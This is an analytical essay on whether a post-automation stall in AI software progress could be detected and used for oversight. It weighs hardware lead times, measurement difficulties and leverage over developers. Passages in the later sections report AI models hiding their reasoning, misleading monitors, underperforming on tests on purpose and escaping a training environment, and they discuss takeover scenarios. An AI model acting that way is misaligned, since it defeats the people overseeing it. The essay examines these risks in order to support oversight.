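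Many construction and testing steps involve waiting for physical processes. Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength. Engineers have to run new equipment for weeks or months to find faults that appear only with time. Advanced factories already use almost no manual workers except for maintenance and repair, so robots would have little left to automate inside them.

But the engineer also calls the main estimate a guess, and the estimate is for a fairly modest kind of AI. After a software-driven acceleration, AI might be far better than the best human engineers, not just faster, and might replace some slow steps with new methods. The engineer would expect a much larger effect if AI helped ASML raise its output from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years, or if AI could predict yields without running wafers.

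*Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, instead identifies a shortage of skilled workers as the main limit. They find that this shortage makes it unlikely that the world will have produced enough chips for more than 10^36 calculations in total by 2034. That ceiling is 100 million times what Davidson and Houlden assume for training the first AI able to automate research, so it leaves plenty of room for more hardware to end a stall.

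AI could help quickly if skilled labour is the main limit, because entry-level technicians can train in 8 to 10 weeks and AI could teach them and guide them at work. It would help much less if the main limit is optics, machine assembly and wafer runs that take months. A forecast of the stall's length depends heavily on which limit matters more.

### Three stages of industrial expansion

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar consider the whole physical economy, not just chip factories. They expect industrial expansion to start later than software-driven acceleration and to go more slowly at first, because data about manual work is expensive to collect and because making millions of robots would take years, whereas a developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system immediately.

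| Stage | What changes | Rough speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human workers | AI plans the work and advises each worker | Output rises about tenfold, once |
| Robot factories | Robots replace manual workers and build more robots and factories | First doubling takes about a year, later ones less |
| Very small machines | Machines on the atomic scale build larger objects | Eventually doubles in days or weeks |

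In the first stage, workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could follow their work and advise them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could make the average worker about twice as productive, close to the level of today's best workers. Better management could triple output, since top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI could move into manual work, doubling the number of manual workers. Together, these gains would increase output 12-fold, which Davidson and Hadshar round to 10.

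A tenfold increase would be large enough to count as massive compute automation if it applied to chips, but chip production probably wouldn't get the full increase. Better advice to workers doesn't make an EUV machine print faster. Top firms are more productive partly because they own better equipment, which others couldn't get immediately. Doubling the manual workforce would also be difficult in countries where most people already do manual work. AI-directed workers could help most with building factories and power plants, and with making parts for more machines.

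The third stage depends on small things being able to reproduce faster than large ones. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are too simple to be a good guide to machines that could rebuild an economy, so Davidson and Hadshar look at animals with brains. Fruit fly populations can double in days in ideal conditions, and rat populations in about six weeks. These examples suggest how fast machines might eventually multiply, but not when anyone could build them.

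### Where the one-year doubling comes from

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling of the robot workforce in two ways. The method they trust more asks how quickly factories could produce enough equipment to replace themselves:

```
Doubling time = value of physical capital ÷ value it produces in a year
```

In 2022 US manufacturers owned buildings and machines worth about twice what they produced in a year, which gives a doubling time of about two years. Labour costs, currently roughly half of the total, would lengthen that time, but robots could shorten it by working day and night. Davidson and Hadshar expect the robots to have the larger effect. They then assume that factories run by very capable AI would be 2 to 4 times as productive, which reduces the doubling time to between six months and a year.

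The other method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and was as good as the most productive workers could do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

That estimate is too optimistic, because the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. If that cost is normally spread over ten years, a robot population that doubled every year would require each year's robots to cover the whole cost of the new factories, ten times as much as before. Building a factory in weeks instead of a year or two would also be very expensive. These corrections raise the estimate to one or two years. Removing the cost of human planning and management brings it back to about a year or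 less.

The one-year figure has several weaknesses:

- The assumed gain from AI control does much of the work. Without it, the first method gives two years.
- The first method covers manufacturing only. Robot factories would also need mines, power plants and transport, and some of these require much more equipment for each dollar they produce.
- An average hides the slowest parts. If everything except EUV machines doubled in a year, the supply of advanced chips still wouldn't double.
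- The conclusion isn't fixed even within the note, which first gives about a year and later "a few years".

Past growth rates leave the timeline uncertain. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, but production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has at times doubled about every two years. Companies could also make the first doublings easier by converting car factories and other existing plants instead of building everything from scratch.

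Later doublings should be faster, because companies get better at making things as they make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar expect the robot population's growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the population. If the growth rate doubles in steps, multiplying the robot workforce by 1,000 would take the times below.

| Doublings of the workforce before growth becomes twice as fast | First doubling takes 1 year | First doubling takes 2 years |
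|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 4 years |
| 3 (similar to the economy as a whole) | 5.4 years | 11 years |
| 5 | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| Growth never gets faster | 10 years | 20 years |

If the first doubling took one year, the first tenfold increase would take between 1.8 and 3.3 years. So even a self-sustaining robot industry might at first grow no faster than computing power does now. Its growth would become much faster only later, and would not begin until robots could do nearly all the work.

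### How much hardware could still add

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that computing power could still grow by about 11 orders of magnitude, with about 6 coming from better chip technology and about 5 from more chip production on Earth. That would be worth more than three jumps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, if such gains continued to improve AI as much as they have so far.

At a growth rate of 2 to 2.6 times a year, 11 OOMs would take 27 to 37 years. Robot factories could make the later part much faster. Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to become the limit before raw materials do. They calculate that 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth could power about 100 trillion humanoid robots if each used as much energy as a human body. When they wrote, fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots had ever been made.

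A stall caused by software's efficiency limit would be temporary unless people chose to prolong it. If software stalled after improving by 3 orders of magnitude, most of the possible growth in effective compute would still be ahead, and nearly all of it would need visible construction.

### A wait of nearly twenty years

*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, an online essay, describes one way the wait for hardware could be very long. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves its successors. Its scenario starts with AI that can build its own successors but learns slowly. To gain a new skill, the AI has to train a new model, which takes weeks or months of computing time. More AI researchers can't speed this up much, because the chips are already in use for training.

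The essay also predicts that growth in computing power will slow. From 2028, shortages of EUV machines and skilled workers would limit the yearly output of new chips. By around 2032, companies would be retiring so many old chips that total computing power would grow even more slowly.

| Step | Time needed | Expected dates |
|---|---|---|
| AI can build its own successors | – | 2028–2032 |
| AI makes robots useful for most work | 2–3 years | 2030–2034 |
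| Industry converts to making robots, until they can build as much computing power as human industry | 3–5 years | 2034–2039 |
| Robot industry grows a thousandfold, doubling every year | About 10 years | 2044–2050 |

The steps add up to 15 to 18 years. With a thousand times as much computing power, training new models takes far less time. AI can then make discoveries in months that would otherwise take it centuries, and software-driven acceleration begins.

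Readers challenged the slowdown in computing power. One argued that TSMC would learn from the current shortage and build enough factory space for 2028 and 2029. The same reader expected chips to keep getting faster, and Google and Chinese companies to add to supply. The essay's author replied that EUV machines limit production more than factory space does, and that newer chips need more EUV exposures per wafer. ASML's October 2026 warning supports the point about EUV machines limiting production, but its plans to expand further make a lasting slowdown less certain.

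Another reader thought companies would mass-produce robots years before AI made them profitable, as they had done with data centres. The author disagreed about data centres, saying that some had existed for AI before ChatGPT, but that spending reached a trillion dollars a year only several years after ChatGPT had shown that people would pay.

The essay offers its long timeline as an upper bound, not a forecast. Its author gives a 50% chance that fast progress starts by 2032, before any of this construction matters. The timeline also describes a wait before software-driven acceleration, while the stall would come after it. AI that had already become a thousand times more efficient could probably make robots useful in less than two or three years, and find ways to shorten the industrial conversion too. The long estimate applies better if a compute bottleneck stops software gains very early,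 when AI still learns slowly.

### Why there might be no gap

Construction could start before the stall. Companies could order more chips and equipment as soon as AI automated research, or earlier if they saw it coming. The wait for new hardware would then be only the lead time remaining when software gains slowed.

The next table combines Davidson and Houlden's simulation with Epoch AI's lead times. It assumes companies place very large orders on the day AI fully automates research. "Slows" means software progress has fallen to twice its old pace.

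| Software run | Software slows | Wait for upgraded factories (ready in month 24) | Wait for new factories (ready in months 48–60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median inputs, limit 88 doublings away | Month 20 | 4 months | 28–40 months |
| Median inputs, limit 44 doublings away | Month 12 | 12 months | 36–48 months |
| High returns (r = 3.6), limit 88 doublings away | Month 4 | 20 months | 44–56 months |

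If AI halved every lead time, upgraded factories would be ready in month 12. In the first run, that is eight months before software slows, so there might be no visible gap. In the third run, the factories would still arrive eight months after software slows. A fast acceleration therefore leaves a clearer gap than a slow one, because it gives builders less time to prepare. This would not hold if AI could already build factories very quickly, as in the rapid scenario.

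Computing power would also keep growing during the software phase, multiplying by 3 to 5 in 20 months on current trends. Some of that growth is already on the way. If AI fully automated research in 2027, software progress might slow in 2028 or 2029, just as TSMC's Tainan factory and the extra machines from ASML began to add to supply. Those projects alone would mostly sustain the current trend. Companies would need to expand computing power much faster than that to restore the speed of the software phase.

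In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Lifland accepts that chip research, chip production and the wider economy have longer lead times than software, but argues that a year of automation might be enough for them to matter. EUV machines have lead times of 12 to 18 months, so a large increase in new chips within one year is unlikely. But AI could use that year to find better designs, raise yields and speed up construction already under way, and those gains would build on each other in the second and third years.

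Developers could shorten the wait further by moving chips from serving customers to research, or by finishing data centres before the chips for them arrived. These steps would matter most in a short stall. They would bring some growth forward without changing how many chips factories could make.

If a stall began in the next few years, it seems reasonable to estimate that hardware would take one to three years to clearly beat its current trend. Upgrading existing factories probably wouldn't raise output enough. New factories would take 4 to 5 years without AI, though TSMC's plans suggest that at least some companies can already build them much faster. A wait of only a few months would require AI to overcome shortages of memory and EUV machines almost immediately. The wait would last ten years or more only if AI were of little use to the people building factories, even after it had made human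 AI researchers obsolete.

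## Whether outsiders would recognise the stall

Two changes could alert outsiders to a stall. Software progress would slow inside the leading AI companies, though most of the evidence for this would be private. Production of chips and power would also grow as companies tried to get past the slowdown. The construction involved would be public, but it might begin while software was still speeding up.

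### What a chip boom would reveal

Greenblatt and Mallen expect AI-driven chip production to make AI's power obvious to everyone, slow progress to the pace of factory construction, and give ASML and the Dutch government a say. They add that these new participants might push for measures to reduce the risk of a takeover.

Chip production was already booming in late 2026, so a further surge could look like a continuation of that boom and might not convince anyone that AI itself had changed.

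Greenblatt and Mallen don't count growth as massive compute automation if investors finance it just because AI impresses them, or if it comes from factories switching from phone chips to AI chips. When they wrote, AI chips made up about 15% of TSMC's most advanced production, so switching all of it would have raised AI chip output nearly sevenfold without any new factories. They expect any real expansion to combine investors' money, AI revenue and AI labour. A new factory looks the same whatever the combination, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether AI itself or only enthusiasm for AI was driving the boom.

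A surge would also take time to stand out. Suppose chip output normally doubles every year.

| Yearly growth in output during the surge | Output compared with trend after one year | Time until output is 10 times the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.5× | 5.7 years |
| 4× | 2× | 3.3 years |
| 10× | 5× | 1.4 years |

If output quadrupled every year, it would be only twice as high as expected after the first year, and people could attribute that to a good year for the industry. Even reaching three times the expected level, which might be enough to make AI's importance obvious, would take about 19 months. How companies expanded might be a better sign than how much they expanded. If factories went up in half the usual time, or ASML's output rose much faster than its workforce, AI would probably be doing some of the work.

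The time it takes to build factories slows progress whether or not anyone understands what is happening. The current boom weakens this effect somewhat, because factories already on order will open over the next few years. But TSMC had little capacity to spare by 2026, so developers could probably gain less by taking over phone chip production than they could when Greenblatt and Mallen wrote.

ASML and the Dutch government have a strong position because no other company makes EUV machines, but they may lack a reason to use it. A supplier with a full order book could treat a further surge as good business. Its influence also covers only future machines, and a developer could keep using the chips it already had. Once AI was capable of taking over, making the situation clear to the world would help much less, and a supplier would find it harder to influence what happened.

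### Why a flat curve is hard to interpret

If scores on a public test of AI ability rise steeply for a year and then flatten, software may have neared its efficiency limit, or research may have run short of chips. But the test may also have become too easy, or the company may be withholding its best model or have paused on purpose.

A test can't show further improvement once models get nearly everything on it right. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

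The trend on a measure can bend even before models reach the top of the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's time horizons using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. An AI that improved at a constant rate would therefore move quickly from a time horizon of 2 minutes to one of 30, and then seem to slow down.

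Unreleased models and deliberate delays both affected the public record in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic used heavily for its own coding and data generation but did not plan to release. The same month, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Delaying a release slows only the progress that outsiders can see, while delaying a training run, as Anthropic did in November, also slows the company's own progress.

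Ordinary technical trouble could also explain a stall. To support the idea that OpenAI had simply failed to scale up pretraining, gw points out that its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI did fail in this way, the long flat stretch in its loss had nothing to do with a limit on software.

Combining companies into one curve can hide what each is doing. nostalgebraist notes that the industry's apparent speed-up in 2024 was OpenAI's, because OpenAI's models set most of the records for a while. Similarly, one company's stall could look like everyone's, or a rival could overtake the stalled company so quickly that the combined curve never flattened.

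Even a large change is hard to date. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, began rising 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizons show a 40% speed-up that began in October 2024. Both probably reflect the same change, but the estimated start dates are six months apart, and one estimated speed-up is more than twice the other.

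### Observations that would separate the causes

| Cause of the flat curve | What observers would expect to find | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency limit | New methods fail even in small experiments, and extra chips bring only modest gains | Mostly the developers |
| Compute bottleneck | Untested ideas pile up, and progress recovers soon after a large batch of chips arrives | Developers, and outsiders who track new data centres |
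| Test too easy | Scores are close to the maximum, while harder tests still separate new models from old | Anyone with access to the models |
| Best model kept internal | Public models stand still, but the company's own research and coding keep speeding up | The developer and inspectors inside it |
| Deliberate pause | Training runs stop or shrink, and chips move to other work | The developer and auditors of its chip use |

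*Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* (2026), an essay from a Redwood Research writing programme, grades evidence on whether an acceleration is likely. Much of that evidence would also help to diagnose a stall.

According to the essay, if progress keeps accelerating after chip supplies near their limits, that is strong evidence that research labour matters more than chips. If progress stalled instead, that would point to a compute bottleneck, especially if it slowed at every company that had stopped gaining chips and continued at those that hadn't. Randomised trials that varied labour and computing power separately would give stronger evidence.

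Organisations with few chips would provide another test. If university groups, or Chinese developers under effective export restrictions, kept finding important algorithms, large-scale experiments couldn't be essential. Methods that worked in small runs and carried over to large ones would support the same conclusion. The essay cautions, however, that leading companies may already have made the same discoveries in secret.

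An efficiency limit would be harder to confirm. Observers could track how many new ideas each researcher produced, or how long the field went between advances as big as the transformer, but people often recognise such advances only years later. Ruling out a limit might be easier. If neuroscientists showed that the brain uses a much more efficient learning algorithm than any AI does, software would clearly have room to improve.

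The essay gives little weight to coding speed, because research taste will probably be the main constraint after full automation. Faster growth at start-ups is also weak evidence, because the whole economy might be growing faster.

The essay's author expects some evidence within a year and reasonably decisive evidence by 2030. If Lifland and colleagues are right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the decisive evidence could come too late.

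A reader of the essay doubted that evidence about present-day research would settle much. AI might learn to expand an ability that people can hardly expand, such as finding good designs with very few experiments, or building up new thinking skills over millions of steps. Measuring how much human researchers achieve wouldn't reveal this. If the first AI systems able to replace human workers didn't set off an acceleration, that would show only that their level of ability wasn't enough. Each further level without an acceleration would make a later one less likely, but perhaps only slowly.

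The author replied that early AI researchers will probably work much like a large human workforce, so weak returns now should still be evidence against an acceleration. That seems right for the start of the process. The reader's point is more worrying for a stall, because finding that one acceleration had run out would not rule out another at a higher level of ability, after more chips or a new kind of training.

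### What companies don't have to disclose

According to the same essay, existing transparency laws mostly don't require companies to publish this evidence, and companies in a race may not volunteer it. The author wants future laws to cover it.

Outsiders can be badly wrong about basic facts such as how much compute a company uses to train its models. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, revealed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 calculations each. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that outside estimates had been far higher. People who overestimate training compute attribute software gains to hardware, so they could miss both an acceleration in software progress and the end of one.

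Letting inspectors in solves only part of the problem. METR's researchers saw a great deal of Anthropic's internal data but were allowed to share almost none of it, a restriction dprkay (2026) complains about in *dprkay's Shortform*. dprkay redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's progress in several ways. One version, which fit the points quite well, showed a jump when the company introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had argued against a jump *alone* as the explanation, but readers without the data can't easily judge how much of the change was a one-time gain, and they would have the same difficulty with a slowdown.

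Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their chips and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on making AI more capable, 19% on serving customers and 4% on safeguards that screen for misuse. Most of the rest goes to other research or stands idle.

Such figures would help identify a deliberate pause, because the 64% would fall. It would probably stay high under a compute bottleneck, or rise as the company took chips away from customers. But it might also fall at an efficiency limit, since more research would no longer be worthwhile, so auditors would also need to know whether recent experiments had succeeded.

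### Perplexity as a common yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use perplexity to compare their models and agree on limits. A perplexity of 2 means a model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is the same as in a choice between two equally likely continuations. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so OpenAI's fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 corresponds to a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1.

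Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. At the 2026 rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in five or six months. He wants developers to agree on a first limit that nobody crosses until people can understand and monitor AI better. One example would be a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

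Regular figures from every company would give outsiders a curve that doesn't depend on product releases. But Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties that Pachocki himself raises, and one matters particularly for recognising a stall. Loss can't fall for ever, because some text is unpredictable however good the model is, and nobody knows how close current models are to the minimum. If the curve flattened, models might have reached that minimum, or developers might just lack chips or good ideas.

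Comparing companies is also difficult. Models split text into pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that this makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic's models get a lower perplexity without being any better. Larsen and colleagues think an independent organisation could fairly easily build a shared data set for evaluating every company. The organisation would also need to correct for the difference in tokens, perhaps by measuring loss per character.

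Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of sharing data but raised three objections to a limit based on loss alone. One was that loss doesn't capture anything a model learns after pretraining. Faisal reports the figures he used for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
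| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

Three models with nearly the same loss have scores that differ by 22 points. A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The pattern extends beyond these two companies. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) examines reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose about half as fast as the best scores overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov isn't sure the same holds for the leading companies, but if it does, their progress could continue at half the normal speed while the loss curve stayed flat.

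Conversely, OpenAI's loss began falling much faster in 2026, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's shows a matching change in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site, describes METR's tentative explanation that OpenAI has relied in different proportions over time on lowering loss and on improving how well its models use extra text to work through a problem. The second kind of progress can raise test scores while loss hardly changes.

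Kaplan's next objection is that companies could cheat by changing how they train a model so that its measured loss gets worse but its abilities don't. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be highly capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones might produce a convincing fake plateau.

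The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to give AI unintended goals. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough that further training could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. AI could then automate research completely while the loss curve stayed flat. They still support the limit as one of several measures.

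Kaplan would track three things besides loss: a model's ability after all training, its skill at evading safety monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would check the figures. The research speedup would be the most useful measure for recognising a stall, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to judge and the one where METR's estimates varied most with the method.

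### Stronger models inside the companies

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and were hard or impossible to contain in internal tests. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought companies should stop training new ones.

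If companies stopped releasing their best models, public tests would measure only the models they chose to sell. Progress on those tests could then flatten while internal progress was at its fastest. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, which would have a similar effect. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back.

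Outsiders can still learn something from what unreleased models do. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results. Mills also links unreleased models to some of the industry's most serious security incidents. But a published proof shows that a strong model exists, not whether the next one is much better, and a company that wanted to hide its progress could stop publishing.

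The companies themselves might misjudge a plateau. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or misled monitors about it. A model that recognised a test might also do badly on purpose. Researchers could then mistake hidden ability for a plateau.

### Mistaking a plateau for the end of the danger

A real stall could still mislead people. Slower progress might make AI seem less urgent just when the systems in use were the most capable yet. The stall wouldn't show whether those systems were safe or could already evade monitoring.

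A plateau can also end quickly. Someone who looked only at OpenAI's pretraining loss in late 2025 could reasonably have concluded that progress was nearly over, just months before the loss began to fall much faster. A stall caused by a compute bottleneck could end just as suddenly, and the construction before the recovery might have looked like ordinary industry growth.

Waiting for certainty would also use up some or all of the stall. A year into the median run of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, software progress has fallen to half its peak speed but is still so fast that most outsiders would probably call it an explosion. If hardware restored fast progress one to three years after the stall began, and outsiders took a year to agree that the stall had begun, they would have at most two years left and possibly none.

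## Whether the stall could be used for oversight

If outsiders recognised a stall a year or two before it ended, their options would depend on who controlled the next phase of progress and how capable AI had already become.

### Who has leverage in each phase

As progress comes to depend more on hardware, more companies and countries gain influence over it. Davidson and colleagues expect control to shift roughly as follows.

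| What drives progress | Who controls it | Countries most involved | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms | United States | Potentially very high |
| Software and chip technology | The same owners, with indirect influence for the semiconductor industry | Also Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | Lower |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | Also mining, construction and energy companies | Also China, the Gulf states and many others | Lowest |

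During the software phase, one country or even one company could pull far enough ahead to concentrate power in itself. Once software gains stalled, that leader would need chips, machines and electricity from others. Suppliers and their governments could ask for safety tests or outside inspections in return.

They would have this leverage only if the developer couldn't buy elsewhere, as is the case with ASML's machines. But many countries can mine metals, pour concrete or generate power, so a developer refused by one could try another. Outside leverage would therefore probably be greatest early in the stall, when progress still depended on a few irreplaceable suppliers in the United States and allied countries. Davidson and colleagues expect a full industrial expansion to favour countries with strong industry and permissive regulation, and perhaps authoritarian countries over democratic ones.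 Influence would then be spread across many more governments, none of which could insist on much alone.

A stall would also shrink the leader's advantage over its rivals. The table shows this for Davidson and Houlden's median run with the more distant efficiency limit, assuming a rival has as many chips as the leader and follows the same path a year later. The doublings in their model measure how much software helps research, and about eight of them equal one OOM of effective compute.

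| Time since the leader automated research | Leader's doublings | Rival's doublings | Leader's advantage in effective compute (difference ÷ 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 35 | 0 | 4.4 OOMs |
| 2 years | 47 | 35 | 1.5 OOMs |
| 3 years | 51 | 47 | 0.5 OOMs |

A one-year lead is at the long end of current estimates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reposted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If leads stay that short, the leader's advantage would be greatest during the software phase and would mostly disappear during the stall, unless the leader owned far more chips or had already used its advantage to gain lasting power.

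### The case that people could use the time

A stall would slow every developer at once, without anyone having to agree to it. Competition is the main obstacle to slowing down on purpose. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warn that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress deliberately. A company that spent three months testing a model would fall much less behind its competitors during a stall than during rapid progress.

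Test results would also stay relevant for longer during the stall. At the peak of Davidson and Houlden's median run, software doubles about every nine days, so by the end of a three-month test, the developer's newest system could be about ten doublings ahead of the one tested. Two and a half years into the run, each doubling takes three months or more, so the tested system would still be close to the best one.

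Governments need the time even more than developers do. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technological and political changes of the century after 1925 happening in ten years, with the Cuban Missile Crisis lasting 31 hours. They compare this to everyone being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day throughout that century. A stall would give officials back much of the lost time.

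People disagree about whether one to three years would be enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that companies should slow the growth of AI's abilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and a stall could provide about that much time. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. On that view, countries would have to agree to prolong the stall, because the US lead over China is far too short for the United States to wait that long alone.

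AI could do much of the safety work. By the time of the stall, a developer would have tens of thousands of AI systems doing research at the level of top experts or better. Under a compute bottleneck, extra researchers would add little to software progress, so moving some of them to safety would slow that progress less than it would during the acceleration. They could look for security flaws, review code and check proofs without many large training runs.

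Anthropic's delay to its next training run in late 2026 is a small example of what a company can do with extra time. Amodei said the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 staff were moving to alignment, security and safeguards, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities. Security flaws are fairly easy to recognise once found, but it is much harder to check whether a model has acceptable goals, and more staff wouldn't necessarily solve that problem.

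AI might also make agreements easier to reach and enforce. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI delegates could negotiate using both sides' secrets, report only the final deal and forget everything else. Other systems could verify compliance without exposing private information, or enforce a treaty on behalf of both parties. Rival developers could use such tools to prove how they were using their chips. But they would first need an AI system they both trusted, and building one is a difficult safety problem.

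This case assumes that people still control AI and can check its work, that developers still obey the law, and that suppliers or governments are willing to use their leverage. These assumptions could hold from the day AI fully automates research, since AI could already do expert-level safety work by then. The case is strongest for a stall at around 1 OOM, when AI would probably still be near the level of the best people. At 3 OOMs, its strength depends on which skills have gone well beyond that level. At 6 OOMs, people probably could no longer check the AI's work well enough to rely on it.

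### The case that they could not

If AI capable of taking over came before the stall, it wouldn't need new factories to defeat oversight. If it had goals its developers didn't intend, it could mislead the officials and developers who relied on it while construction continued, and people might believe they had used the time well.

OpenAI's leaders write that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). MacAskill and Moorhouse write that people who know how persuasive AI can be might stubbornly reject its arguments, whether sound or not. Officials could then ignore good safety advice along with bad.

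The argument from takeover-capable AI holds only if software gains alone can produce such AI and nobody has reliably aligned it. It starts to hold at around 3 OOMs if Davidson and Houlden are right that AI would by then be significantly superhuman in many broad domains. By 6 OOMs it would very probably hold unless developers had solved alignment in time.

The company's owners might take control before the AI could. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the risk of a human power grab to come earlier than the risk of an AI takeover, because AI could more easily help people who are already powerful take control than take control on its own. More capable AI built later couldn't restore the balance of power, since the same people would control it.

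This argument assumes that a group can turn a software lead into lasting political or military power before rivals catch up and without much new hardware. It might therefore apply even to a stall at 1 OOM, especially if a government supported the group. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* counts competition as a protection against concentrated power, and leads would narrow during a stall, strengthening that protection. But a leader who saw rivals catching up would also have a reason to act quickly.

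Rivals would have strong reasons to build as fast as possible, because near an efficiency limit more chips would be almost the only way to get ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that such races reward whoever takes the most shortcuts on safety, and more careful competitors may lower their standards to keep up. A country that skipped environmental reviews or model tests could have its data centres running sooner.

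This argument needs only two premises, that rivals expect more hardware to bring a large advantage and that they can't verify each other's restraint. It could hold at any stall level, and it gets stronger the more each chip can do. Companies do sometimes pause even when their rivals don't. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training environment. But the escape prompted that pause, and a stall might come without any such incident.

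A race is probably the most likely of these problems, but it would reduce the value of a stall the least. Factories would still take time to build, and governments could use that time to prepare or impose conditions on suppliers.

### What people could leave to later AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss the view that nearly all preparation can wait until after superintelligence. The argument is that a misaligned superintelligence would take over and nothing else would matter, while an aligned one could solve the remaining problems better than people can.

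They accept this reasoning for some work. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery enormously, a little more manual searching today adds almost nothing. Much of the technical work for a stall, such as writing large sets of tests or the software to verify an agreement, is probably similar. Once AI researchers existed, they could do most of it quickly.

Waiting fails if a problem arrives before AI can help with it, most clearly in the case of takeover or power grabs. It also fails when the solution takes years for reasons that AI can't do much about. A treaty can take years to negotiate, and political leaders usually hold office for several years. Most leaders in office at the start of a one- to three-year stall would still be there at the end, so anyone who wants more responsible leaders during the stall has to work on that beforehand.

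A stall after full automation would come too late for some kinds of oversight. MacAskill and Moorhouse, for example, suggest that machine-learning researchers could organise and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross agreed limits. Refusing to work would have little effect once AI had automated their jobs.

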